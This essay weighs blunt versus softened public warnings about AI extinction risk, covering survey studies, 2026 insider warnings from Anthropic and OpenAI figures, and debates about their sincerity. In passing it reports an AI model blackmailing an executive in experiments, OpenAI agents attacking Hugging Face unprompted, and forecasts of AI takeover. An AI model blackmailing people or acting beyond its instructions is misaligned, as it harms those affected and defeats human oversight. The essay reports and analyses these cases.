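In the comments, Soares's position turned out to be less bold than it first appeared. A commenter called Buck argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had told the drafters his version would be *less* likely to pass. He had thought it would improve the public conversation and do more good if it did pass. (He admitted that hindsight might have coloured his memory.)

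The two sides could therefore agree about a bill's chances and still disagree about which bill to write. Suppose a mild bill has a 40% chance of becoming law and would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, while a blunt one has a 4% chance and would cut it by 2 points:

- mild bill: 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 points
- blunt bill: 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 points

The blunt bill is a tenth as likely to pass as the mild one, but its expected value is twice as high. If it would cut the risk by only half a point, its expected value would be 0.02 points, and the mild bill would be better.

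A failed bill can also affect what people think. Soares thought SB 1047 gave the impression that annual reports would more or less deal with the problem, and that its effect on the debate was somewhere between neutral and quite bad. Buck thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it was far from everything he wanted. To settle how the bill affected officials' views, they would need to know what officials believed before and after the debate.

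### Did bluntness change Washington?

As the endorsements came in, the friend who had helped draft SB 1047 told Soares that they were "slightly breaking" the friend's picture of what people could say in Washington. But the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been blunter. Bluntness might have worked in 2025 even if it would not have worked in 2023.

Another commenter had met strong resistance to including the words "extinction" and even "AGI" in a report on AI they wrote mostly in 2023. By 2025, they said, entire government offices took AGI seriously, where two years earlier you would have been lucky to find one person who did. They gave most of the credit to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which had no detectable effect on the AI experts in Field's experiment. It could still have influenced officials, since the experts had probably heard more of its arguments before, but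 the commenter's account is one person's impression.

Buck thought the Overton window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed that this mattered, but said that congressional staff had received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner with the alarmed official took place before some of the most striking advances. He also thought blunt people deserved some of the credit because they had spent years explaining the danger to politicians.

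Both are probably partly right. Someone who hears a warning and then sees AI systems improve has more reason to believe the warning, and may not know which of the two persuaded them. The timing of a warning therefore matters too, since a speaker who had talked only about bioweapons in 2023 would have had no earlier warning to point to in 2025.

### Speaking plainly to someone who isn't convinced

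Soares originally advised people to present their concerns as obvious and sensible. Buck objected that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when the audience doubts it. Listeners may think the speaker considers them stupid or doesn't know how many people disagree, and they may not feel able to ask for reasons. Buck had made this mistake himself in a talk, which someone then criticised in a blog post.

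He recommended stating your concerns plainly while showing that you know which parts are contentious. For example, he tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares agreed that it helps to understand what the listener believes, and said nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. He considered it obvious that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless.

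Another reader noticed that Soares's examples of courageous sentences mostly begin with "I", while his cowardly examples are about what "we can all agree" on or what listeners ought to care about. Sentences about the speaker's own views leave listeners free to disagree, so speakers can be completely open about their beliefs without pressing anyone to share them.

Buck also doubted that policy staff were as timid as Soares claimed. He said the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 would readily say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. Soares thought even that sentence was cowardly, and compared it to suggesting a discussion of "gravity risks" instead of shouting "stop" when a car is speeding towards a cliff. He also thought saying something in private takes less courage than writing it into a bill.

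A third commenter thought Buck and Soares were arguing about different things, Buck about how confident people sound and Soares about how willing they are to describe a strange future. That seems to explain much of the disagreement. For example, a lobbyist can argue very confidently for safety tests without ever mentioning that they expect AI to kill everyone.

Some people have a better reason to avoid the message Soares recommends. One commenter said that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly just say that AI development is ridiculous and should stop, because a movement to stop it could make things much worse. The commenter compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. Someone else replied that people with these doubts often give outsiders the impression that they would rather continue developing AI,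 when they would stop if everyone else did. The first commenter admitted having made this mistake and promised to say more often, "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

That sentence states a preference without recommending a policy, so even a cautious adviser can use it. Soares's advice works best in this form. He is asking people to be blunt about their own views, which may be less dramatic than his.

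### Starting with artists

An organiser at the campaign group PauseAI had tried recruiting people through concerns other than extinction, expecting that they would later come to worry about extinction too, as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but got "literally zero uptake". Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention.

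After about a year, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should put extinction at the centre of everything it did. The group could still protest about current events, such as Google DeepMind breaking a safety commitment, but should explain that it cared about them because of the risk of extinction.

The organiser's story is useful evidence against the assumption that people are more easily persuaded by lesser concerns. It is weak evidence that talk of extinction persuades them better, because PauseAI apparently didn't try both messages on the same people. The artists may have ignored its material because they had never heard of PauseAI or wanted payment for their work rather than a pause. A scared newcomer in the same thread had argued for starting with jobs and deepfakes, which people can already see, because opening with AI taking the planet apart would get blank stares. After hearing the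 organiser's story, the newcomer moved somewhat towards the blunter approach.

### Advice from MIRI and the Center for AI Safety

MIRI had already chosen to be blunt. When it moved its main effort to policy and communication in 2024, it said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide, because it believed nothing less would save humanity. Politicians usually compromise, so this is an awkward request, but a milder one wouldn't achieve MIRI's goal even if they granted it. Bluntness makes more sense for MIRI than for a group that thinks better safety tests could prevent most of the danger.

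One MIRI staff member disagreed with the plan and thought it would do more good to take technical arguments, ideally with experimental evidence, to government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than to take philosophical arguments to the public.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, gives gentler advice. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends beginning with values that everyone shares, such as wanting technology to work as intended. It also advises people to listen first, avoid hyperbole, explain how they came to be worried, and use current incidents, such as deepfake fraud, to illustrate what more capable systems could do.

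It tells people to replace the jargon "existential risk" with "human extinction", which is blunter, or with "worst-case outcomes". It doesn't advise hiding the worst outcome. The advice is mostly about framing, and Soares could follow nearly all of it. He would object only if someone began with deepfakes and never mentioned extinction.

The Center for AI Safety also warns against leaving people without hope, and suggests mentioning that governments are testing AI models and that citizens can write to their representatives. A speaker who agrees with MIRI can honestly recommend writing to a representative. But if they believe only a worldwide shutdown will work, presenting today's testing as a reason to expect survival would be softening their view.

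### An evening at Harvard

Soares helped test his own message at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

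About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose among seven bands and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring bands, 40–60% and 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
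|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The talk seems to have worked best on newcomers, 60% of whom moved up. None of the ten self-described experts did, but eight of them didn't move at all, and the group is too small to conclude that experts find the case less convincing the more they hear of it.

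The audience was self-selected and already worried. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they found the talk absurd, the results would leave out the reaction that advocates of a softer message fear.

There was also no comparison group, so the same audience might have become just as worried after hearing a milder account of the danger, or after talking about AI with their neighbours for an hour. At most, the results show that a blunt speaker didn't alienate most of a sympathetic audience.

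The question assumed that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to intervene could answer 90% and still think humanity will probably survive. The 70% therefore doesn't measure the audience's overall p(doom). It is still useful to campaigners, because the case for intervention depends on how bad things would be without it.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The number who agreed rose from 83 to 85, and the number who strongly agreed rose from 65 to 76. Since 93% of the audience agreed at the start, the event could persuade few more people to agree. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, so Soares may be right that the public is readier for this message than many policy staff assume. However, agreeing with a sentence doesn't commit people to anything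 or show that they would vote differently because of it.

### Reading about doomsday

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested readers who hadn't chosen to hear a warning. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science for a study of views about AI. Most read fairly neutral articles that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms. Another 97 read a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and a report of experiments in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

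After reading the Doomsday packet, people thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. The data fit a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in confidence in safety testing about 37 times better.

The Doomsday group's views about who is responsible when AI causes harm, and about AI replacing workers, hardly changed. The results on whether humans could lose control of AI were inconclusive, which is surprising because this is the belief a warning about extinction most needs to change. The questions about control were worded differently before and after the reading, which may have hidden a shift. The questions about testing also differed, so the fall in confidence in testing is less certain than the Bayes factor suggests.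 Hou and colleagues tested for changes within the Doomsday group without comparing it with another group.

For the neutral articles, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its language. If the same is true of warnings, speakers would gain little by describing the same danger in softer words and would have to change the content instead. But this would need its own test, because describing AI in human terms differs from describing it in frightening terms.

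Neither study measured whether people supported a law, called a politician or remembered the warning a month later. These outcomes are worth measuring because the gloomy messages in the climate experiment described earlier made people more willing to share information but less willing to do tedious work.

Organisations that brief legislators, such as Control AI, are well placed to run a better test. They could choose at random whether to open each meeting with extinction or bioweapons, then record how many legislators asked for a second meeting, spoke publicly or supported a bill. They would also need to count everyone who refused to meet them, because a list of persuaded politicians can look impressive whether the group approached 50 or 1,000.

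### Ridicule or obscurity

One of Soares's commenters described two ways for AI pessimists to fail. They can attract a lot of attention but lose the argument and mostly be ridiculed, or they can convince everyone who looks into it while politicians remain too busy to care. Bluntness makes them more likely to be ridiculed and less likely to be ignored. The commenter thought being ignored was the bigger problem in 2025. That problem is probably smaller since the public warnings of September 2026, so a speaker now gains less attention by being shocking and has more to lose by being careless.

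Another commenter warned that the window for blunt talk can close again. The commenter said climate activists had shown they were serious by gluing themselves to roads and going on hunger strike, but didn't seem to have increased support for climate policy much. The commenter thought Greta Thunberg's "How dare you" speech was possible and effective in 2019 but wouldn't be now, and that politicians might be praising Soares's book only in private for the same reason.

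One difficulty with Soares's argument about suspicion is that if a mild proposal makes people doubt that you believe in the danger, you can always look more sincere by doing something more extreme. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who favours moral outrage, took the argument further in the same discussion. He said that people who accuse the AI industry of endangering every child, but won't call its leaders and staff evil, look as though they don't mean it. He wanted campaigners to shame and ostracise the leaders and staff until they quit, and cited the movements against slavery and landmines as successful uses of moral stigma.

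Several people objected. One said that many people at AI companies were contributing to an atrocity but weren't evil, and that you can't simply apologise if you wrongly call someone evil. Another thought that stigma works once most people agree with you, and that a small movement that tries it too early mainly damages its own reputation. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found the thread's comparisons with Nazis abhorrent and said they gave him no wish to engage with the people making them.

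Soares, who was moderating, considered it on topic to ask whether reluctance to call something evil is a failure of courage, but thought arguing about whether employees of AI companies are evil would be unproductive. That distinction is sensible because a speaker's estimate of the danger is not evidence about the character of people who disagree, and warnings need to reach people like Barak.

### The attack on Altman's home

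In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Afterwards, people claimed that apocalyptic talk about AI encourages violence.

Investigators can document some parts of that claim better than others. Physical evidence can establish what an attacker did, and messages and writings can show what the attacker believed about AI and whose work they had read. None of this shows that the attacker would not have attacked if those writers had been milder. The attacker may have been looking for a cause, or may have picked up the same fear from the many executives who have said that their own products could be catastrophic.

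A single attack also can't show whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely. Suppose ten million people hear that AI will probably kill everyone, and this raises each person's chance of committing a serious attack by one in ten million. We would expect one extra attack, so the warnings could cause violence even if nearly all pessimists are peaceful. But well-known executives also attract violent people for other reasons, so one attack could also happen even if the warnings had no effect.

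People who speak bluntly had given parts of an answer before the attack. Yudkowsky's reply in "Death With Dignity", that there were no plans left for panic to disrupt, is a poor answer because it considers harm to plans but not to victims. Ladish's point that violent schemes are dumb and unlikely to work is more relevant. MIRI's position that only a worldwide shutdown by governments can prevent extinction supports this point, because attacking one executive would leave his company and its rivals running. Such an attack would also make governments less willing to listen to anyone who shares the attacker's fears.

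This argument should persuade anyone who accepts all of MIRI's view, but a frightened person may hear only the first half. Blunt speakers can reduce that danger by explaining why violence would be wrong and would fail, and by telling people what they can do instead. They can also describe what a company is doing without calling its staff monsters. Miller's proposal seems more dangerous in this respect than anything Soares recommends, though Miller asked for ostracism, not violence.

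Lowering the stated probability would probably help much less. If probability neglect applies to extinction, a person who might turn violent on hearing "60%" could react much the same way to "10%". To remove the motive for violence, speakers would have to avoid mentioning extinction at all, which would also keep the warning from the millions of people who would have responded peacefully.

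## Can warnings and reassurances from AI company insiders be taken at face value?

Many of the bluntest warnings of late 2026 came from people who work for AI companies or sit on their boards. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called it reckless not to take these insiders seriously, since they have seen models that the public hasn't. But insiders often own shares in these companies, and what they say can affect their careers and the value of those shares.

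Insiders' interests could push them to overstate or understate the risks. Sounding alarmed can attract investors and favourable rules, as Ng argued, while sounding calm can protect a job or an outside evaluator's access to a company's models. The same executive may have reasons to sound alarmed to a senator and calm to a customer.

### Who gave the 10% figure?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The post had over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

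The famous percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and replied to Coxon that night. Axios quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and giving his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Hubinger's switch from "we" to "I personally" was easy to miss. The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributes the estimate to Anthropic in its summary but to Hubinger in the article itself. The Irish Times credited it to a "whistleblower" and changed the deadline to 2030. These mistakes matter because an official estimate would be an admission that regulators and investors could hold Anthropic to. A personal estimate commits only Hubinger, though he had more to lose by giving it than someone who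 had already left the company.

A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". He also said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

None of them was describing the models people use today. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Hubinger, in a follow-up, called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." Anthropic's August assessment had also found a low risk, though the company said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

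Anthropic's "low" and Hubinger's "more than 10%" can both be sincere, because they refer to different systems. But an insider can use the first to avoid mentioning the second. If a minister asks how dangerous AI is and an insider says only that current models pose little risk, the insider is softening, as defined here, and the minister will probably come away too relaxed.

### Is the alarm marketing?

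Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that she was shocked by the posts, but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", because Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching stock-market listings. Others accused the companies of inviting rules that would favour them. These suspicions are reasonable, but a company that feared its product would also want rules, and might also be about to sell shares. To tell whether the fear is real, we need to look for actions that it would explain but marketing wouldn't.

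One way insiders can make their warnings more credible is to give something up. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He did still own shares in OpenAI, so he might profit if alarm made investors more eager to invest in AI generally. But he also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would be unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

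Coxon also volunteered facts that weakened his case. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what pressure would make it do later. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. If he had only wanted attention, he would probably have claimed more.

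A second test is whether people say the same things in private. If extinction talk were a sales pitch, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than among friends. Coxon reported the opposite, that people who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear privately. In a later interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Axios's reporters had also spent months talking to dozens of insiders, who sounded increasingly spooked.

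The Axios interviews are useful evidence, but the insiders knew they were talking to reporters. Internal messages written before anyone expected publicity would be better. The marketing theory would look strong if staff joked in those messages about how well the doom talk was selling, and implausible if they were making plans for their families.

Changes of mind are informative too. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article in Obsolete, draws on a journalist's interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, conducted in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users. Most of those who discussed timing said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. People paid to spread alarm would have little reason to admit this. But most of the people the article names worked outside the AI companies, so it is better evidence about the safety movement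 than about executives.

The evidence that AI companies seek regulation for their own benefit is mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for possible exemptions from antitrust law, so that AI companies can agree on safety standards and a slower pace. That would benefit a company already near the front. But he also points out that two state laws on AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which makes these laws a poor way to shut out small competitors.

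### Reassurance deserves the same suspicion

People who call the danger exaggerated often also have money at stake. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal objected to treating Jensen Huang as a neutral source of reassurance, since Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies depend on. Huang may be right about the risk, but he has more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone.

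Insiders can also reassure themselves. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers felt trapped. If their companies stopped, less careful people would take over, and if they continued, they might take part in "enormous harm themselves", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). The argument for continuing may be correct, but it also lets people keep interesting, well-paid jobs, so they should demand better evidence for it than for a less convenient conclusion. Coxon thought Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped justify pressing ahead.

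Anthropic used this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. It said that if it paused while others did not, it would leave the industry to less cautious rivals. Whether or not that was wise, anyone who had found the pledge reassuring learned that it lasted only until the company decided the drawbacks of keeping it were too great.

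### Amodei in January and September

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urged people to avoid "doomerism". He used the word for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, as well as for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He thought that some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that their language and extreme demands had caused a political backlash.

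Very few pessimists believe that doom is inevitable. Hubinger's figure leaves as much as a 90% chance that it won't happen within a decade. Amodei used one insulting word for both near-certainty and an off-putting style, which made it easier to dismiss someone who calmly estimates a 60% chance of doom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was trying to help but also "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Amodei later wrote, in September, that people had accused Anthropic itself of hype and "doomerism".

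Amodei forecast in January that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He denied that dangerous misalignment was inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but thought it had "a measurable probability". These phrases are vague, since a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a person who puts it at 1% can both say the odds are good. The forecast is also conditional, and Amodei complained in the same essay that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple precautions. A reader could agree with the whole essay and still think the odds are poor without sensible policies.

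His view of a slowdown seems to have changed much more. In January he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" fundamentally untenable. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. On 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

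Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

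Amodei had written in his January essay that much stronger action might become justified, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Because he said months earlier what would change his mind, it is harder to accuse him of inventing a reason for the change.

But in January he had objected to slowing down mostly because he doubted anyone could do it. He argued that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could enforce an agreement. An attack by OpenAI's agents doesn't make an agreement with China any easier to enforce. In September he still thought a global pause unlikely and wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He hoped to gain a year or two without halting training.

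That is fairly close to the "slight moderation" he had accepted in January, when he wanted to deny chips to autocracies and let democracies use their lead to build more carefully. His plans therefore conflict less than his slogans do. But a politician could reasonably have concluded from the January essay alone that asking companies to slow down was a waste of time, and would have thought it urgent after reading only the September essay.

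Amodei's pessimism about slowing down could be self-fulfilling, as Critch had warned that pessimism about cooperation could be. The Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that on the day Amodei finally asked for a slowdown, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right. Agreeing in a post is easy, but it is more than Amodei's January essay would have led anyone to expect.

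### A letter with a thousand names

Amodei had already shifted his position by the end of July, when he and more than 1,000 other people in the technology industry called on Washington, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked for international coordination.

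"Slowdown" suggests something more drastic than many signatories wanted. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argued that most of them were happy for AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents expected, and wanted only to prevent a far more extreme acceleration. He quoted Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour.

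The letter is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, because an Anthropic employee took little risk by signing something the chief executive had signed. But the large number of names may have made it easier for others to speak, for the reason Tyre gave. The letter could also hide disagreement, since someone who privately wanted a complete halt could sign the same text as someone who wanted slightly stricter testing.

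### The warnings of November 2026

In November, Mother Jones collected three even more alarming statements, none from a member of an AI company's staff. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and produced *AI 2027*. Paul Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September and was speaking for himself. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

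| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Outcome | Period | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 8 September | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "could" |
| Hubinger | 8 September | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | ">10%" |
| Marks | 8 September | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | The next few years | "could" |
| Christiano | September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "the very near term" | "meaningful risk" |
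| Amodei | 12 September | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet | 6–12 months | "could" |
| Kokotajlo | November | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | 2027 | "it seems like" it will happen |
| Christiano | November | A disaster kills very large numbers of people, or the government is overthrown | Six months | "reasonable chance" |
| Cotra | November | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year | Some evidence "naively implies" it |

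The predicted outcomes differ so much that the person who gave the shortest period isn't the most pessimistic. The swarm Amodei described would do enormous damage without killing everyone. Kokotajlo and Cotra were estimating when a technology would arrive, although Cotra also expected the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

Christiano has given more numbers than the others, but they are easy to mix up. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Inc. Russia, which implies that most of the risk lay in the second and third years. 24 Kanal's *Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться* (2026) reports that in November, at a lecture in Toronto, he said there was about a 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop people living normal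 lives within a year, for example by killing or enslaving them. He thought the chance of a takeover was about even if companies built AI as fast as they could.

Christiano's estimate rose fivefold in two months if the two one-year figures describe the same outcome. They may not, because 24 Kanal's description is less precise and both accounts are in Russian, while Christiano spoke in English. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which is almost exactly the sentence Soares recommends. That statement doesn't specify when they will die, but Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* presented it as a forecast for the near future, and 24 Kanal said AI accidents could become the most likely cause of death within months.

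24 Kanal also asked why Christiano would sit on OpenAI's board if he thought its products might destroy humanity, and whether talk like his was meant to distract the public. His record makes it unlikely that he meant to distract anyone. He had already estimated a 10–20% chance of a deadly AI takeover in 2023, when he ran a nonprofit and had no post at an AI company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). Joining the board doesn't seem to have made him less worried or more flattering to the company. When he joined, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

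He also told people not to rely on his presence. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes him as saying that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Outsiders could verify little in November. METR had just reported that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the report, but Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access, and one researcher who co-wrote the report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Cotra agreed with critics that people needed far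 more concrete evidence.

OpenAI published richer data that same month and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. If the whole industry were exaggerating to impress investors, OpenAI would have had good reason to report a larger increase. A cynic could call a large speed-up hype for investors and a small one a cover-up to discourage regulation, but a theory that fits any result can't help us decide whom to believe.

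The three warnings aren't fully independent either. Christiano and Cotra are married, and Mother Jones describes their field as a small world where many premises are hotly contested. It calls the fear of a government overthrow within six months an outlier, since even in that world most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. It also says the general mood has gone from worry to something like panic.

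Kokotajlo's remark, "I am scared, sad, and angry", fits that description. An admission of fear is honest, and may persuade people who distrust polished statements. According to research on fear appeals, it is more likely to get people working if they also hear about something they can do. His organisation does offer a course of action, suggesting that the United States could begin with rules for its own companies and later extend them internationally, which would also slow China by leaving it with weaker American models to use.

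People who warn about short periods take a further risk. If Christiano's 20% is right, there is an 80% chance that nothing of the kind happens within a year, and many people will then say he was wrong.

### Officials who call the warnings harmful

After GPT-5's release, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, similarly said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it was now "effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo described their posts as "deranged and/or dishonest".

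One disappointing product is a fair reason to expect AGI a bit later, but it can't show that a superhuman system would be easy to control. Stuart Russell said in the same set of interviews that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". By the following summer, agents from the same company had broken into Hugging Face. Sacks and Krishnan spoke too soon, but that doesn't make them dishonest. Kokotajlo's insult has the same weakness as Leahy and Alfour's charge of lying, since people can be badly wrong and still mean what they say.

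The objections to Amodei's September essay were less about whether the danger was real than about competition between countries. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. That charge had some basis, since Amodei had asked democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. Neither objection is a reason to think the risk is smaller.

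### Sincere people can still be wrong

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, is willing to believe that the insiders are sincere but doubts that they know what they claim to know. He thinks that systems built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, and that Silicon Valley's belief in salvation through technology explains both the insiders' fear and their determination to continue. He sees their posts as an admission of recklessness. He wants companies to stop building one narrow type of system, agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks.

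Newport's explanation fits Marks's remark about senior employees. They may be more worried because they see more evidence, or because the people who joined early and have since become senior always believed that AI would transform or destroy the world. Someone could test these explanations by checking whether individual employees become more worried as they gain access to new models or were already that worried when they arrived.

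Singal replied that people often use this community's odd beliefs and lifestyles as a shortcut for ignoring its arguments. He is right that strangeness isn't evidence against a claim, but a milder version of Newport's point still holds. An insider's fear should count for more when it comes with evidence outsiders can examine, such as an incident report, and for less when it rests on beliefs the person held before joining.

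The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more sceptical of forecasts of AI doom. She thinks they reveal little about the world, that some people may make them partly as marketing, and that they can do harm. She told The Irish Times that panic can paralyse people or make them ready to give more power to undeserving people who promise safety. She also warns against companies that sell risk management while adding to the risk. She thinks technology executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers would protect them, while most of the danger falls on people who have no say.

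Her fear of paralysis is the familiar morale argument, and the evidence for it is no stronger when an executive makes the forecast. Her concern about power is more specific to insiders. If the only people who understand a danger are those creating it, a frightened public may let them write the rules. That is a reason to be careful about the remedies insiders propose, but their silence would leave the public with even less power, because it wouldn't know there was anything to decide.

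Amodei's plan could both add to Véliz's worry and ease it. Antitrust exemptions would give AI companies more freedom to make agreements with each other. But outside evaluators with desks, badges and company laptops could see what the companies are doing and hear whether staff talk the same way in the office as they do in the press. How much this would help depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission, and in METR's case, Anthropic still decided what the public could read.
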